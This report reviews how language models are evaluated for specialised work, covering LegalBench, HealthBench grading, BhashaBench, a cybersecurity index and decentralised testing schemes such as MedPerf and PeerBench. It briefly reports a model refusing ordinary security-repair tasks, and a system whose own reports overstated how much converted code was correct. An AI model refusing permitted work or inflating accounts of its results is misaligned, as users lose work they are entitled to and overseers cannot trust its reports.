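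2. The software represents the meaning of each question and each stored item as a list of numbers, then retrieves the items closest to the sample questions.
3. A language model removes items that are clearly off topic.

To check the results, ten people who work in language processing rated the top 20 items for each of 71 uses. Three people rated each item, for 4,260 judgments in total. A relevant item counted as 1 and a partly relevant one as 0.5.

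| Kind of use | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| School and professional subjects | 0.96 |
| Broad skills, such as creative writing | 0.80 |
| Practical applications | 0.74 |
| New uses that practitioners suggested | 0.70 |
| Uses that already have a dedicated test | 0.58 |

The first three figures probably overstate how well the tool works, because for these groups people checked only the ten uses on which an automatic judge had rated the tool highest. The raters often disagreed, mainly over whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant. A lawyer or doctor might also be stricter about items in their own field.

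The team then looked for gaps by changing one detail of a task at a time. When the task was to write a function in Python, 87% of the retrieved items were relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that programs in Go could therefore mistake a high coding score for evidence about its own work when hardly any of the items involved Go. An automatic judge produced these percentages, but a simple keyword search showed the same trend.

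Finding items on the right topic isn't enough to get a consistent ranking of models. In one test with eight models, those that did best on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come almost last on related HellaSwag items, where the task was instead to complete a passage.

A hospital or law firm could use such a tool to find which parts of its work public tests already cover, then write new items only for the rest. It would still have to check that the items require the right skill, as with ONEBench's topic searches.

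### Which tests last longer

New items take experts' time to produce, so it matters how long they remain useful. Akhtar and colleagues found that older tests and tests with fewer items tended to be more saturated. They also examined whether other features are associated with tests remaining useful for longer. The 60 benchmarks they studied include LegalBench and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

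| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Free-form answers (31 benchmarks) instead of fixed choices (28) | No meaningful difference |
| Varied questions (46) instead of questions from a template (14) | No significant difference |
| Several languages (16) instead of English only (44) | Less saturation, but these tests were 16 months younger on average |
| Expert-written items instead of crowdsourced ones | Less saturation at similar ages, but the groups differed in age overall |
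| No documented quality problems (20) instead of some (40) | Less saturation, but these tests were about 21 months younger on average |

Having experts write the tests is the most promising of these approaches for domain-specific benchmarks. The paper's summary states that this makes tests more resistant to saturation, but the analysis supports a weaker claim, because benchmark age could explain part of the difference. Age has only a modest effect, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

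Larger tests have an advantage partly because the saturation formula gives a lower index when there are more items, even if the models' scores stay the same. But the benefit is real, because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models.

Regular updates, which Akhtar and colleagues recommend, don't always prevent saturation. LiveBench regularly changes its questions to limit contamination, but it had a saturation index of 0.99, with the best models scoring about 79%. None of the study's six hypotheses compared general-purpose with domain-specific benchmarks, so it doesn't show which kind lasts longer.

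### What people do with the scores

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, three in policy and eight on products. The product group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

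A better score was usually enough for academic researchers, who needed to beat earlier methods on a benchmark to publish. People in product and policy had to decide whether a model was good enough to release, or how dangerous it was, and they couldn't determine that by comparing it with another model. One software developer had never seen a company use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product.

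Several interviewees had therefore built their own tests, but often found these insufficient too. A scientist who wrote safety tests based on an employer's policy said it was impossible to know how people would use a model. The scientist also wanted trials with real users, and worried when colleagues treated a good score as permission to launch. In addition, one measure in the tests would improve as another got worse, so there was no single number on which to base a decision.

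Even a clear score can be hard to interpret. An engineer who built tests for industrial customers described models scoring 70–80% on a legal benchmark. A buyer can't tell from that score alone whether to use the model now or wait until it reaches 95%. Knowing how people do on the same test would help, because 75% looks very different if lawyers score 60%. Staff at another company judged the output themselves, with no automatic tests, because the differences that mattered were too subtle.

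Speech recognition was an exception. People in that field were satisfied with their benchmarks, which usually measure the share of words the system gets wrong, and this is close to what users care about. They still wanted human testing too. This suggests that a narrow test is most useful when success is easy to define and count, which is harder for legal advice than for a transcript.

Some of the interviewees' solutions would make their tests hard to share. The engineer with industrial customers kept all test data private and used only model providers that agreed not to retain it or train on it. A policy researcher had experts write both the questions and the marking rules, then let them see how changes to the rules affected the grades. Such a test might suit its purpose well, but an outsider couldn't easily run it or mark the answers.

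The 19 interviews by Hardy and colleagues can show why people distrust a score, but not how common each reason is. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), which draws on 12 interviews, states the same limit on its own findings. Hardy and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts, referrals and social media, and few of those interviewed had rejected benchmarks altogether. Interviewees may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were.

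Models have improved greatly since 2024, but success is still hard to define. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), another study based on 19 interviews, covers people who build products on existing language models in fields including healthcare and law. It reports that they have to assess qualities that depend on the setting and are often hard to define.

### Steering and certifying

Koyejo, who also worked on the interview study by Hardy and colleagues, attributes the split between the groups to the decisions they have to make. Some people use a score to steer, for example to find out whether a new version of a model is better than the last, which requires only that the better model gets the higher score. Others use it to certify that a model is ready for use, so the score itself must indicate something specific about the model, such as an acceptably low error rate. By this standard, the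 old ImageNet test was good for steering but poor for certifying.

Who is harmed by a mistake also depends on how the score is used. A team that relies on a misleading score may waste a training run, while wrongly certifying a model may harm patients or customers who had no part in the decision. A company can reduce this risk with a pilot, but regulators often have to set a standard in advance, and developers will then optimise their models to meet it.

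Koyejo is only partly right to argue that critics such as Raji and colleagues attack benchmarks as certificates, while defenders are thinking of how they steer research. Raji and colleagues also argue that benchmarks can steer research badly. In the 1960s, they write, the focus on chess led AI researchers to concentrate on methods for searching through possible moves and to neglect other approaches.

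A narrow test can be used for either steering or certifying, so the two purposes don't correspond neatly to general and domain-specific benchmarks. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) illustrates both uses in systematic reviews, in which researchers try to find all the studies on a question. To compare models, evaluators run them on reviews that people have already completed. To decide whether to use a model in a new review, they test it on a random sample of that review's abstracts. They set a limit beforehand on how much relevant evidence the model may lose, calculate the uncertainty, and return the work to people if the model exceeds the limit.

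A certifying test of this kind can require many local items. If a model overlooks a share $p$ of relevant studies, the probability that it overlooks none of $n$ relevant studies in a sample is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the reviewers will accept a model only if it finds every relevant study in the sample. They need 59 relevant studies in the sample to have less than a 5% chance of accepting a model that misses 5% of relevant studies. If only 2% of abstracts are relevant, people would have to label about 3,000 abstracts to find that many. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with the same confidence would take 299 relevant studies, or about 15,000 abstracts.

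However, the reviewers need to test only the model they plan to use, and no one else has to use the same abstracts. A local test can therefore certify a model without being comparable with tests elsewhere, as long as its users have another way to choose which model to try. Local testing is hardest for small organisations. A clinic with only a few dozen relevant cases would have to pool them with those of similar clinics.

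## Case reports of test suites written by practitioners and volunteers

People at different institutions who want to pool their test cases have to agree on which questions to include and what counts as a good answer. The makers of five shared suites settled this in different ways.

| Suite | Source of the items | What counts as a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench (2022), language tasks of all kinds | Volunteers | Each task's author decides, subject to review |
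| LegalBench (2023), mainly American law | Legal professionals and existing datasets | Lawyers' labels, subject to legal review |
| HealthBench (2025), medical conversations | OpenAI and 262 physicians | A language model applies criteria that physicians wrote |
| BhashaBench V1 (2025), Indian professions | Indian examination papers | The examiners' answer keys |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (2026), software security | Two companies and a university group | Working repairs, or flaws that experts have confirmed |

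### BIG-bench and its hard subset

Anyone could write a task for BIG-bench and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared software project that its maintainers can discuss and correct before accepting. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists the project's pull requests, including improvements to the description of its task review process.

The suite grew to more than 200 tasks. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* describes some of them, such as playing chess, guessing a film title from emojis and taking a role in a mock trial. The organisers also gave the tasks to a team of people, who could search the internet. No model beat the best person on any task, though the best model beat the average person on some tasks.

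Most of the tasks soon dropped out of regular use. Later in 2022, another team reduced the suite to BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they removed any task that:

- had more than three subtasks or fewer than 103 examples
- had no scores from human raters
- needed marking by anything other than multiple choice or an exact match
- was one on which a model had already beaten the average rater

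That left 23 tasks, about a tenth of the suite, though the version on the Open LLM Leaderboard had 24. Most of these rules favour tasks that are easy to run and mark, unlike a mock trial, which has no single correct answer for a program to match. The subset therefore made models easier to compare, but it lost much of the variety that outside authors had contributed.

BIG-Bench Hard was a standard test of general reasoning until leading models passed 90% and developers stopped including it in their reports. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) partly attribute the high scores to the test's design. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers per question, so a model can get about half of those questions right by guessing. In a task about geometric shapes, the answer is always "triangle" when the drawing has three line commands, so a model can answer by counting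 commands instead of working out the geometry.

Kazemi and colleagues, nearly all at Google, replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one. They revised each new task until two Google models scored below 70% on it. This may make the test especially hard for models that resemble those two.

When the team published the new suite in February 2025, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which low scores pull down sharply. A model that scores 80% on one task and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a harmonic mean of 9.4%. In plain accuracy, the best results were 23.9% for general-purpose models and 54.2% for reasoning models. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores no longer show how hard the suite is for current models.

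Volunteers gave BIG-bench its range, but it took one company's researchers to replace the part that had worn out.

### LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to the legal profession. It names BIG-bench as an inspiration and argues that lawyers should help write the tests because they will be supervising the models. The paper has 40 authors, including computer scientists as well as lawyers.

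The 162 tasks come from 36 data sources. Legal professionals wrote some by hand, and the team adapted others from existing datasets, including CUAD. Some sources supplied many more tasks than others, so they have more influence on an average that weights every task equally.

Guha and colleagues asked legal professionals for tasks that were useful in practice or that tested an interesting legal skill. A firm therefore can't assume that a model with a high overall score will be useful in practice. The firm has to look at the individual tasks, which the suite groups by type of legal reasoning.

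The paper illustrates four of the six types with one case. Amy sues a company called BusinessMart in a US federal court, which must determine the company's principal place of business. BusinessMart sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

1. Issue-spotting means recognising the legal question, which the court has already stated in this case.
2. Rule-recall means knowing that, under a Supreme Court decision, the principal place of business is where senior officers direct the company.
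3. Rule-application means noticing that the chief executive and the board work in California.
4. Rule-conclusion means answering "California".

The other two types are interpreting legal texts and understanding how a legal argument works. Scoring each type separately can show whether a model doesn't know the law or can't apply it, which a single score for "law" would hide.

Under LegalBench's guidelines, would-be contributors first send the organisers a description of the task and its data. The organisers review the task for legal correctness and robustness, then work with the contributor to add it. Tasks can cover any country's law but must be in English. The organisers don't accept the LSAT, the American law school admission test, because it tests general reasoning and reading, and requires no legal knowledge.

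Contributors are invited to co-author future papers, which is a cheap way to obtain expert work, the main expense of a test such as CUAD. But a task needs only 50 examples, and many have no more than 100. If a model gets 80% of 50 examples right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so a single task can't distinguish two models of similar ability.

The paper's results cover 20 models from 2023 and are long out of date, but the suite remained in use, partly because HELM's lighter version includes it. Narrow suites usually lack someone to run them on many models, and inclusion in a broad suite can provide that.

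### How HealthBench marks an answer

OpenAI ran HealthBench itself and brought in outside experts. *TheraAgent* (2026), a paper about a system for planning medical treatment, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed over the course of a year.

Good medical advice can take many forms, so each conversation in HealthBench has a rubric, or list of criteria. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes something an answer should avoid.

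Suppose a user writes that their parent has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether to wait until morning. An invented rubric for this question has four criteria, and a model's answer meets three of them.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +10 | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms, such as shortness of breath | +5 | No |
| Explains why waiting is dangerous | +5 | Yes |
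| Recommends a home remedy | −6 | Yes |

A second language model, the grader, checks the answer against one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}=\frac{10+5-6}{20}=45\%.$$

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this method on 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. GPT-4.1 graded each criterion in a separate request, and the median summary had 12 criteria.

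The number of points assigned to each criterion can matter as much as the criteria themselves. If the penalty for the home remedy were 10 points, the same answer would score 25%. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion counts more than another and doesn't formally link its criteria to medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace. But guidelines may offer little help in judging how clearly a model explains something to a frightened relative.

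### How far physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 decisions by 186 of the physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Each case had about two decisions, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, while 81.8% was specific to individual cases.

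OpenAI's original analysis found 55–75% agreement, both between physicians and between physicians and models. These figures are lower than the 22.5% would suggest, probably because they give the rarer verdict the same weight as the more common one. On a measure weighted this way, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was 0.709 in OpenAI's analysis and 0.707 when *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample.

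When marking answers, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians roughly as well as they agree with each other. Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, so an average score can be informative, but a hospital should not rely on the mark for any single answer.

More seriously, rubrics can miss dangerous mistakes. If the answer about chest pain also recommended ten times the safe dose of aspirin, its score would not change, because none of the four criteria mentions aspirin.

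*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether graders notice errors by having them score answers and copies of those answers with an error inserted. A grader that always scored the copy with the error lower would get 1, and one that couldn't tell the two apart would get 0.5. On 154 pairs with dosage errors, GPT-4.1 got 0.555 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of three graders, got 0.630, so changing the grader helped only a little.

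HealthBench also has 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. These could catch errors that nobody anticipated, but graders agreed much less on general criteria than on those written for a specific question. Specific criteria are more reliable but catch an error only if a physician thought of it in advance.

### A developer that marks its rivals

OpenAI led the work on the test, makes the usual grader and develops some of the models being tested. According to *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), the company announced in June 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default free model, performed about as well as OpenAI's frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. This compares only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between OpenAI and its rivals.

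The scores could be biased in several ways. Hong found that models tend to favour their own output, so GPT-4.1 might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. OpenAI also tuned the benchmark and its prompts to GPT-4.1, and scores vary somewhat with other graders. Even with a neutral grader, a company that defines a good answer is likely to train its models to give such answers.

Outsiders can check some of this because they have the rubrics and the grader's instructions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists HealthBench and the related HealthBench Professional among the tests the company runs. The page is a better source than a developer's announcement or a press release like the one from Medscape, a medical information company, promoting its own results on HealthBench Professional.

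However, repeating the test does not show whether the grader is fair. GPT-4.1's marks could match physicians' marks well on average and still be too high for OpenAI's models. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to compare the two sets of marks separately for each developer's models.

### A suite from Indian examinations

A translated test keeps the subjects of the original. MMLU's question about an encyclopedia salesman, translated into Hindi, would still be about American law. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 74,166 questions from more than 40 kinds of Indian examination. The questions, 52,494 in English and 21,672 in Hindi, cover agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine.

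The topics on which models did badly included Panchakarma, a group of cleansing treatments in Ayurveda. A simple question might be "Which treatment involves induced vomiting: vamana, virechana, basti or nasya?" The answer is vamana. None of MMLU's 57 subjects covers Ayurveda, so no translation of MMLU would include such a question.

The team used scanning software to read the examination papers and a language model to separate the questions from the answers. Experts then checked the results for accuracy, ambiguity and natural phrasing. Because the examiners had already supplied answer keys, this approach takes much less work than writing rubrics. But the papers were public, so models may have trained on them.

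GPT-4o scored 76% in law and 60% in Ayurveda. This gap more likely reflects a lack of knowledge than harder questions, because the Ayurveda set had the highest share of questions rated easy (53%). Models also did better in English than in Hindi. This gap is harder to interpret because the English set is more than twice as large, so the two sets can't contain all the same questions.

The open and commercial models were also scored differently. For open models, the team compared the probabilities of the possible answers, while commercial models had to write out a response. Qwen3, an open model, averaged 67.3%, and GPT-4o, a commercial one, averaged 66.2%. This difference doesn't establish which model is better, because the Llama and Falcon results on MMLU showed that a change in scoring method can shift scores by far more than one point.

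Lawyers might also object to using exams as tests. Guha and colleagues argue that professional exams don't always represent the work people use models for. BhashaBench covers subjects that general tests leave out, but more than 90% of its questions are multiple-choice, as MMLU's are. It tests whether a model has the knowledge an Indian lawyer or farmer needs more directly than whether it can do their work.

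### The Cyber Index Alliance

On 25 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how well models find and repair security flaws in software, along with an alliance of companies that advise on the index or supply tests for it. Artificial Analysis runs the models and combines the results, so the companies can contribute specialised tests without each using its own testing procedure.

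| Test | Supplier | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Finds a flaw in real software and repairs it without breaking anything (120 private tasks) |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | Finds flaws that experts have confirmed (private) |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Berkeley RDI, a university group | Finds, reproduces and repairs memory errors (131 tasks from a set of 920) |

The other two founding partners, IBM and Nvidia, advised on the scope and method. Both also develop their own models, so they have an interest in what the index measures.

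Each supplier had published results from its own test before the index appeared. Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, describe a version that uses 50 files from one open-source project, in which people had confirmed 231 flaws. Recall ($R$) is the share of these flaws that a model finds, and precision ($P$) is the share of its reports that are correct. The score is

$$100\times\frac{5PR}{4P+R},$$

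which gives recall more weight because a missed flaw stays in the software. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a precision of 96.3% but a recall of only 30.7%, for a score of about 35.6.

Vercel doesn't reveal which project or files it used, so a company can't check whether the test code resembles its own. Ubl and Dodds argue that models can't simply be reproducing the published fixes, because they would then find nearly all the flaws. That is convincing evidence against complete memorisation, but a model could still have memorised a few of the fixes.

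Vercel has a commercial interest in the subject. It promotes its own scanning tool, deepsec, and ran the benchmark through AI Gateway, a service it sells that gives access to models from many developers. Vercel therefore gains more from convincing readers to scan their code often than from any particular model ranking first.

Collinear's position is more delicate because some of the developers in the ranking could be its customers. Collinear AI (2026) states in a press release that it builds evaluations, training environments and training data for frontier models. A model trained on similar exercises could have an advantage even if the test stayed secret, as in Hardt's comparison with a student who crams for an exam.

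The two suppliers' results also show a problem with refusals. Anthropic's Fable 5 was missing from Vercel's results because it declined security work, but it came first on Collinear's original 100 tasks, with 47%. Refusal and failure are equally unhelpful to a security team, but only a model that refuses might do the work if its developer changed the restrictions. Artificial Analysis displays safety blocks separately from successes, so readers can tell refusals from failures.

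A supplier's influence on a ranking depends on the weight of its test. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 15% of its general Intelligence Index to FrontierCode 2.0, a private test written by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Another 15% goes to AA-Briefcase, one of Artificial Analysis's own tests. When the current version of the index appeared in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Gaining about seven points on a test with a 15% weight raises a model's index score by one point, so a single supplier's test could decide first place. The Cyber Index has only three tests, so at least one must count for a third or more.

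### A general shortlist and a test of one's own

A company can also use general rankings to choose a few candidate models, then test them on its own work. YourBench, a free tool from Hugging Face, makes the second step cheaper by generating a test from the company's documents. McConnon reports in *AI's new benchmark rule* that the tool's makers reproduced seven parts of MMLU for under $15 in total, and that the models ranked in the same order as on the original.

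MMLU is a fairly easy case, because a tool can turn a factual text into questions with definite answers. Contracts or patient records require more judgement. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher, told McConnon that success on parts of MMLU doesn't mean the tool will work well on other material. A company would at least need its own experts to check a sample of the questions and answers.

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) from the software services company EPAM test models inside working software. They assume that users have already shortlisted models from general rankings. Their method has eight steps, from defining an application to choosing a model and monitoring it afterwards. They tried it on three applications: moving databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL, answering questions from documentation, and automating customer support for businesses.

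Each application has its own data and scoring method. The team fixes the test plan before running it and records the conditions with every result. The software blocks comparisons between results from different conditions. The team also runs an agent that does nothing, because a test that gives it a good score must be faulty.

In the database application, the team checked 216 pieces of converted software against a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. The system's own reports were more favourable. A buyer who relied on them, or only checked that the new database installed without errors, would have overestimated the model.

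A test result from one system may not hold for another, even a similar one. Within one company, the same change to the instructions improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points on one installation, reduced it by 3.4 points on a second and made no difference on a third.

The tests were also noisy. A language model judged whether converted code kept its meaning, and it changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when it judged them again, although the team had set it to answer as consistently as possible. In one application, the judging cost more than twice as much as the conversion itself. Some comparisons used small samples or a single run, and in the documentation test the judge came from the same family as one of the competing models. Grynets and colleagues therefore present their results as observations about these applications, not as a ranking of models.

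This method is a practical way to combine the two kinds of benchmark, using general rankings to rule out weak models and a local test to choose among the strong ones. The main danger is shortlisting too few models. Epoch AI's own tasks, for example, separated two models that were roughly tied on its general index, so a company that tested only one of them could have missed the better choice. But each extra candidate adds to the cost. The results also stay within the company unless it has a reason to share them.

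### Training people to build benchmarks

Local testing requires skills that many organisations may not have. In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) propose courses in "benchmark carpentry" for everyone from undergraduates to professionals. The name and format come from Software Carpentry, a programme that has taught basic computing to scientists since 1998. Its short courses cover practical skills such as programming and tracking changes to code.

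They list a lack of expertise in benchmark design among the main obstacles, along with the cost of computing and uncertainty about how published results apply to a particular field. They base this on their experience with teaching, US government programmes and MLCommons, an organisation that develops benchmarks. Many work at national laboratories and universities, so they know the problem first-hand, but their experience can't show how common it is in hospitals or law firms.

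The review by Bean and colleagues offers more systematic evidence. Most of the benchmark builders they studied did not compare results statistically. If specialists often omit such basic steps, a clinic's staff would probably need help with them. Grynets and colleagues also based some of their safeguards on faults they found in their own tests.

Poor practice doesn't prove a lack of skill. Researchers may know how to calculate a margin of error but leave it out because reviewers don't ask for it. If so, stricter rules from journals and conferences would help more than courses.

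The proposed training also reflects its origins in scientific computing. Much of it concerns speed, memory, energy use and hardware choice, although it also covers the design of fair and repeatable tests. A lawyer who wants to test contract review would benefit more from lessons on choosing representative cases, writing marking criteria and measuring whether two experts agree. The lawyer would also need time to do the work, which a course can't provide. LegalBench's offer of authorship gives academics a reason to spend that time, but a practising lawyer or doctor may have little use for another publication.

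## Prototypes in which many parties hold, write and grade the tests

Organisations with the skill and time to write tests still need a way to run each other's tests and a reason to trust the results. Researchers have built four prototypes for this. The Decentralized Evaluation Protocol leaves each test's answers with the test's author, and MedPerf sends models to hospitals that can't release their data. PeerBench lets many people write tests and rate each other's, while CoEvalChain pays many evaluators to run the same test. Only MedPerf has a published record of use at independent institutions.

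### Keeping the answers on the author's server

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEP*, want to reduce the work of using someone else's benchmark. Two language-processing conferences in 2025 produced nearly 700 papers related to benchmarks, and most benchmarks come with their own file formats and scoring scripts. Central harnesses usually require the author to convert the data to the harness's format. The protocol leaves the data alone and standardises the messages between three programs:

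1. The benchmark server holds the test in its original format. It supplies the questions, with the prompt that the author chose, and marks the answers.
2. The client runs on the user's computer. It fetches the questions, keeps track of the run, and slows down if a model's provider limits requests.
3. The adapter translates the client's requests into the form that a particular model accepts.

The client passes the questions to the model through the adapter, collects the answers and sends them to the server, which returns a score. If the server runs on the author's computer, the answer key never leaves it. An author willing to publish the key can instead release the server program for others to run.

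Since the prompt and the marking code stay with the test, two users should not get the kind of reversal that different harnesses produced for Llama and Falcon on MMLU. But users still run the models, and the server receives only the answers, so it can't verify whether they came from the named model or a stronger one.

In January 2026, the team tried the protocol on 12 models and 10 benchmarks, using 18 million tokens and 130 GPU hours. Most results were unsurprising. The models scored similarly on older tests such as ARC and BoolQ, and larger Qwen3 models did better than smaller ones.

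Oddly, Gemini 3 Flash did relatively badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in mathematical reasoning, but a fault in the set-up could also explain it. They report no scores from another harness that could help show which explanation is right. The trial therefore shows that the software can run familiar tests, none of which came from a profession such as law or medicine.

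Peng and colleagues also had eight people with experience of language-model research prepare 12 benchmarks in four ways.

| Method | Average minutes per benchmark | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Write a script | 45 | 109 |
| Adapt the benchmark to OpenEval, a central framework | 92 | 215 |
| Adapt the benchmark to the protocol | 69 | 162 |
| Reuse a benchmark that someone has already adapted | 3 | 0 |

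The first three times include writing and checking the code, but not reading about the benchmark or running it. The three minutes for reuse can't include waiting for a full run, because one run in the paper took more than two hours.

A script is the quickest option for one user. If $n$ users each write a script for the same benchmark, they spend $45n$ minutes in total. With the protocol, one user adapts the benchmark and the others reuse it, for a total of

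$$69+3(n-1).$$

Two users therefore need 72 minutes with the protocol and 90 without it. Ten users need 96 minutes instead of 450.

This comparison favours the protocol, because the users could also share one script or reuse a benchmark from OpenEval, and the study didn't time either option. The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of adaptation, where the protocol saved 23 minutes per benchmark. Hospital staff would probably take longer than these participants with any of the methods.

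The protocol hides the answers but not the questions. In the paper's log of a remote run, the client downloads the questions before the model answers them. A developer could keep the questions, pay experts to answer them, and train the next model on the questions and answers.

A user might also be able to work out the answer key, because the server can return detailed scores. If these show which answers were right, three submissions are enough for a test with four options per question. The user answers A to every question, then B, then C, and any question marked wrong all three times must have the answer D.

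*MedBench v4* (2025) describes a Chinese service for testing medical models that has some protection against this. The service also keeps the answers on its server, but it limits how often users can submit and gives them randomised selections of questions. It is centrally run, so hiding answers doesn't require decentralisation. The protocol's advantage is that test authors can keep their own answers instead of entrusting them to a central service.

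By February 2026, the team had adapted more than 60 benchmarks but had only simulated remote use, with six servers. The protocol can't yet test agents on tasks such as developing software, so it could not have run Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work.

### Sending the model to the data

Sometimes the questions must be kept confidential as well as the answers, as with a patient's scan or the agreement in *PolicyGuard* that could not leave the company. The non-profit consortium MLCommons therefore designed MedPerf to send the model to the data, which it calls federated evaluation. In federated learning, by contrast, the model also trains on the data at each site.

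Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe how it works:

1. A committee, which might include clinicians, regulators and patients' representatives, defines a clinical task, a method of labelling the data and a way of scoring models. It supplies software for preparing data and calculating scores, along with an example model. MedPerf's administrator must approve the benchmark.
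2. Hospitals label their own data and use the committee's software to convert it to a common format and check it.
3. Developers package their models, and the committee admits those that pass a compatibility test.
4. Each hospital downloads the models and the scoring software and runs them on its own data.
5. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them.

The central server keeps the scores and a record of which models each site has run. It stores neither patient data nor models.

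The largest use in the 2023 paper was a competition to outline brain tumours in scans. Hospitals on six continents, 32 in total, tested 41 models. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025), which reports on the competition, points out that such competitions typically use small, curated test sets from a few centres.

Of the four prototypes, MedPerf comes closest to combining local relevance with comparability. Each hospital learns how the models perform on its own patients, and every hospital uses the same models, task and scoring software. Suppose model A averages 85% over all sites and model B averages 83%, but at one hospital with older scanners A scores 70% and B scores 80%. That hospital should choose B, but it could not have learned this from the overall averages. The shared models could also help put the hospitals' tests on one scale.

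These scores are comparable only within a single task, and only if hospitals label their scans consistently. If doctors at one hospital draw tumour outlines more generously, scores there may change even though the patients and models are similar. Outsiders can't look at the scans to find out why a score is low. Hospitals can also withhold results after seeing them, which would bias the overall average if they mostly withheld bad ones.

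Early users found the documentation not detailed enough and errors hard to trace. Administrators also received so little information about the datasets that they had to check by hand whether each one suited a model.

MedPerf has since become easier to use. MLCommons describes a browser interface that seven sites in North America and Europe used to test a brain-tumour model on 1,568 scans. The study's leader, Evan Calabrese, said the sites could work at different times without live support. His comment comes from MLCommons' own announcement, and the study tested only one model. The study is therefore evidence that the software is practical, but not that hospitals use it to choose between products.

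Developers also have reason for caution, because a hospital that receives a model could copy it. The 2023 paper left model owners to protect their own models. It suggested that MedPerf could reach commercial models such as GPT-4 over the internet, but patient data would then go to the model's provider, and privacy would depend on the provider's legal and technical safeguards.

*Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August 2026 that MedPerf now runs on Google's confidential computing service, which isolates a test while it runs so that neither the patient data nor the model's code is exposed. This could persuade more developers to take part, if hospitals are willing to run the test in the cloud.

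*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which presents another medical platform, gives MedPerf only partial credit for making data consistent, because each benchmark has its own preparation software. A hospital that joins several benchmarks may therefore have to prepare similar records several times.

### Tests that count only once

MedPerf relies on a committee to define each test. PeerBench lets many authors contribute tests, then uses peer review to decide how much each test should count. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, compare it to a supervised university entrance exam, where the questions are secret until the day and nobody sits the same paper twice. It works in six steps:

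1. An author submits a test and a program for scoring it. The system records a hash, a short code calculated from the files that would change if anyone altered them. The author therefore can't swap questions after seeing the results.
2. Every registered model takes the test once. The author records the answers and calculates the scores.
3. The server assigns at least three reviewers at random. They see small samples of the test as images, rerun the scoring on them, and rate the test's quality as −1, 0, 1 or 2. The test's final quality is an average that gives more weight to reviewers with better reputations.
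4. The server calculates how much the test will count towards the models' overall scores.
5. The server retires another test to make room, starting with any that have a weight of zero and otherwise taking the oldest. It publishes the retired test with the reviews and the models' answers, and never uses it to score a new model.
6. The server updates everyone's reputation.

In the full design, authors and reviewers also put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct.

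The hash proves that a test hasn't changed, but not that it stayed secret. A test's author could send the questions to a friend at an AI company before submitting them. The questions also reach the developers' computers during testing, because PeerBench contacts each model through a connection that the model's developer provides. The developer could then train its next model on questions that are still in use. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge this risk and call for tests in a sealed environment, but their prototype doesn't have one.

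Publishing retired tests lets outsiders check them for errors, but it means the tests can't include patient records or confidential contracts. Constantly replacing tests is also expensive when experts have to write them, and few organisations could afford to retire a test like CUAD after one round. The approach better suits subjects where new questions are cheap to write, such as translating recent text.

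### How reputation changes a test's weight

If a test has quality $q$ and its author has reputation $\rho$, its weight is

$$w=\max\left\{0,\;0.7q+0.3\min\left(2,\frac{\rho}{100}\right)\right\}.$$

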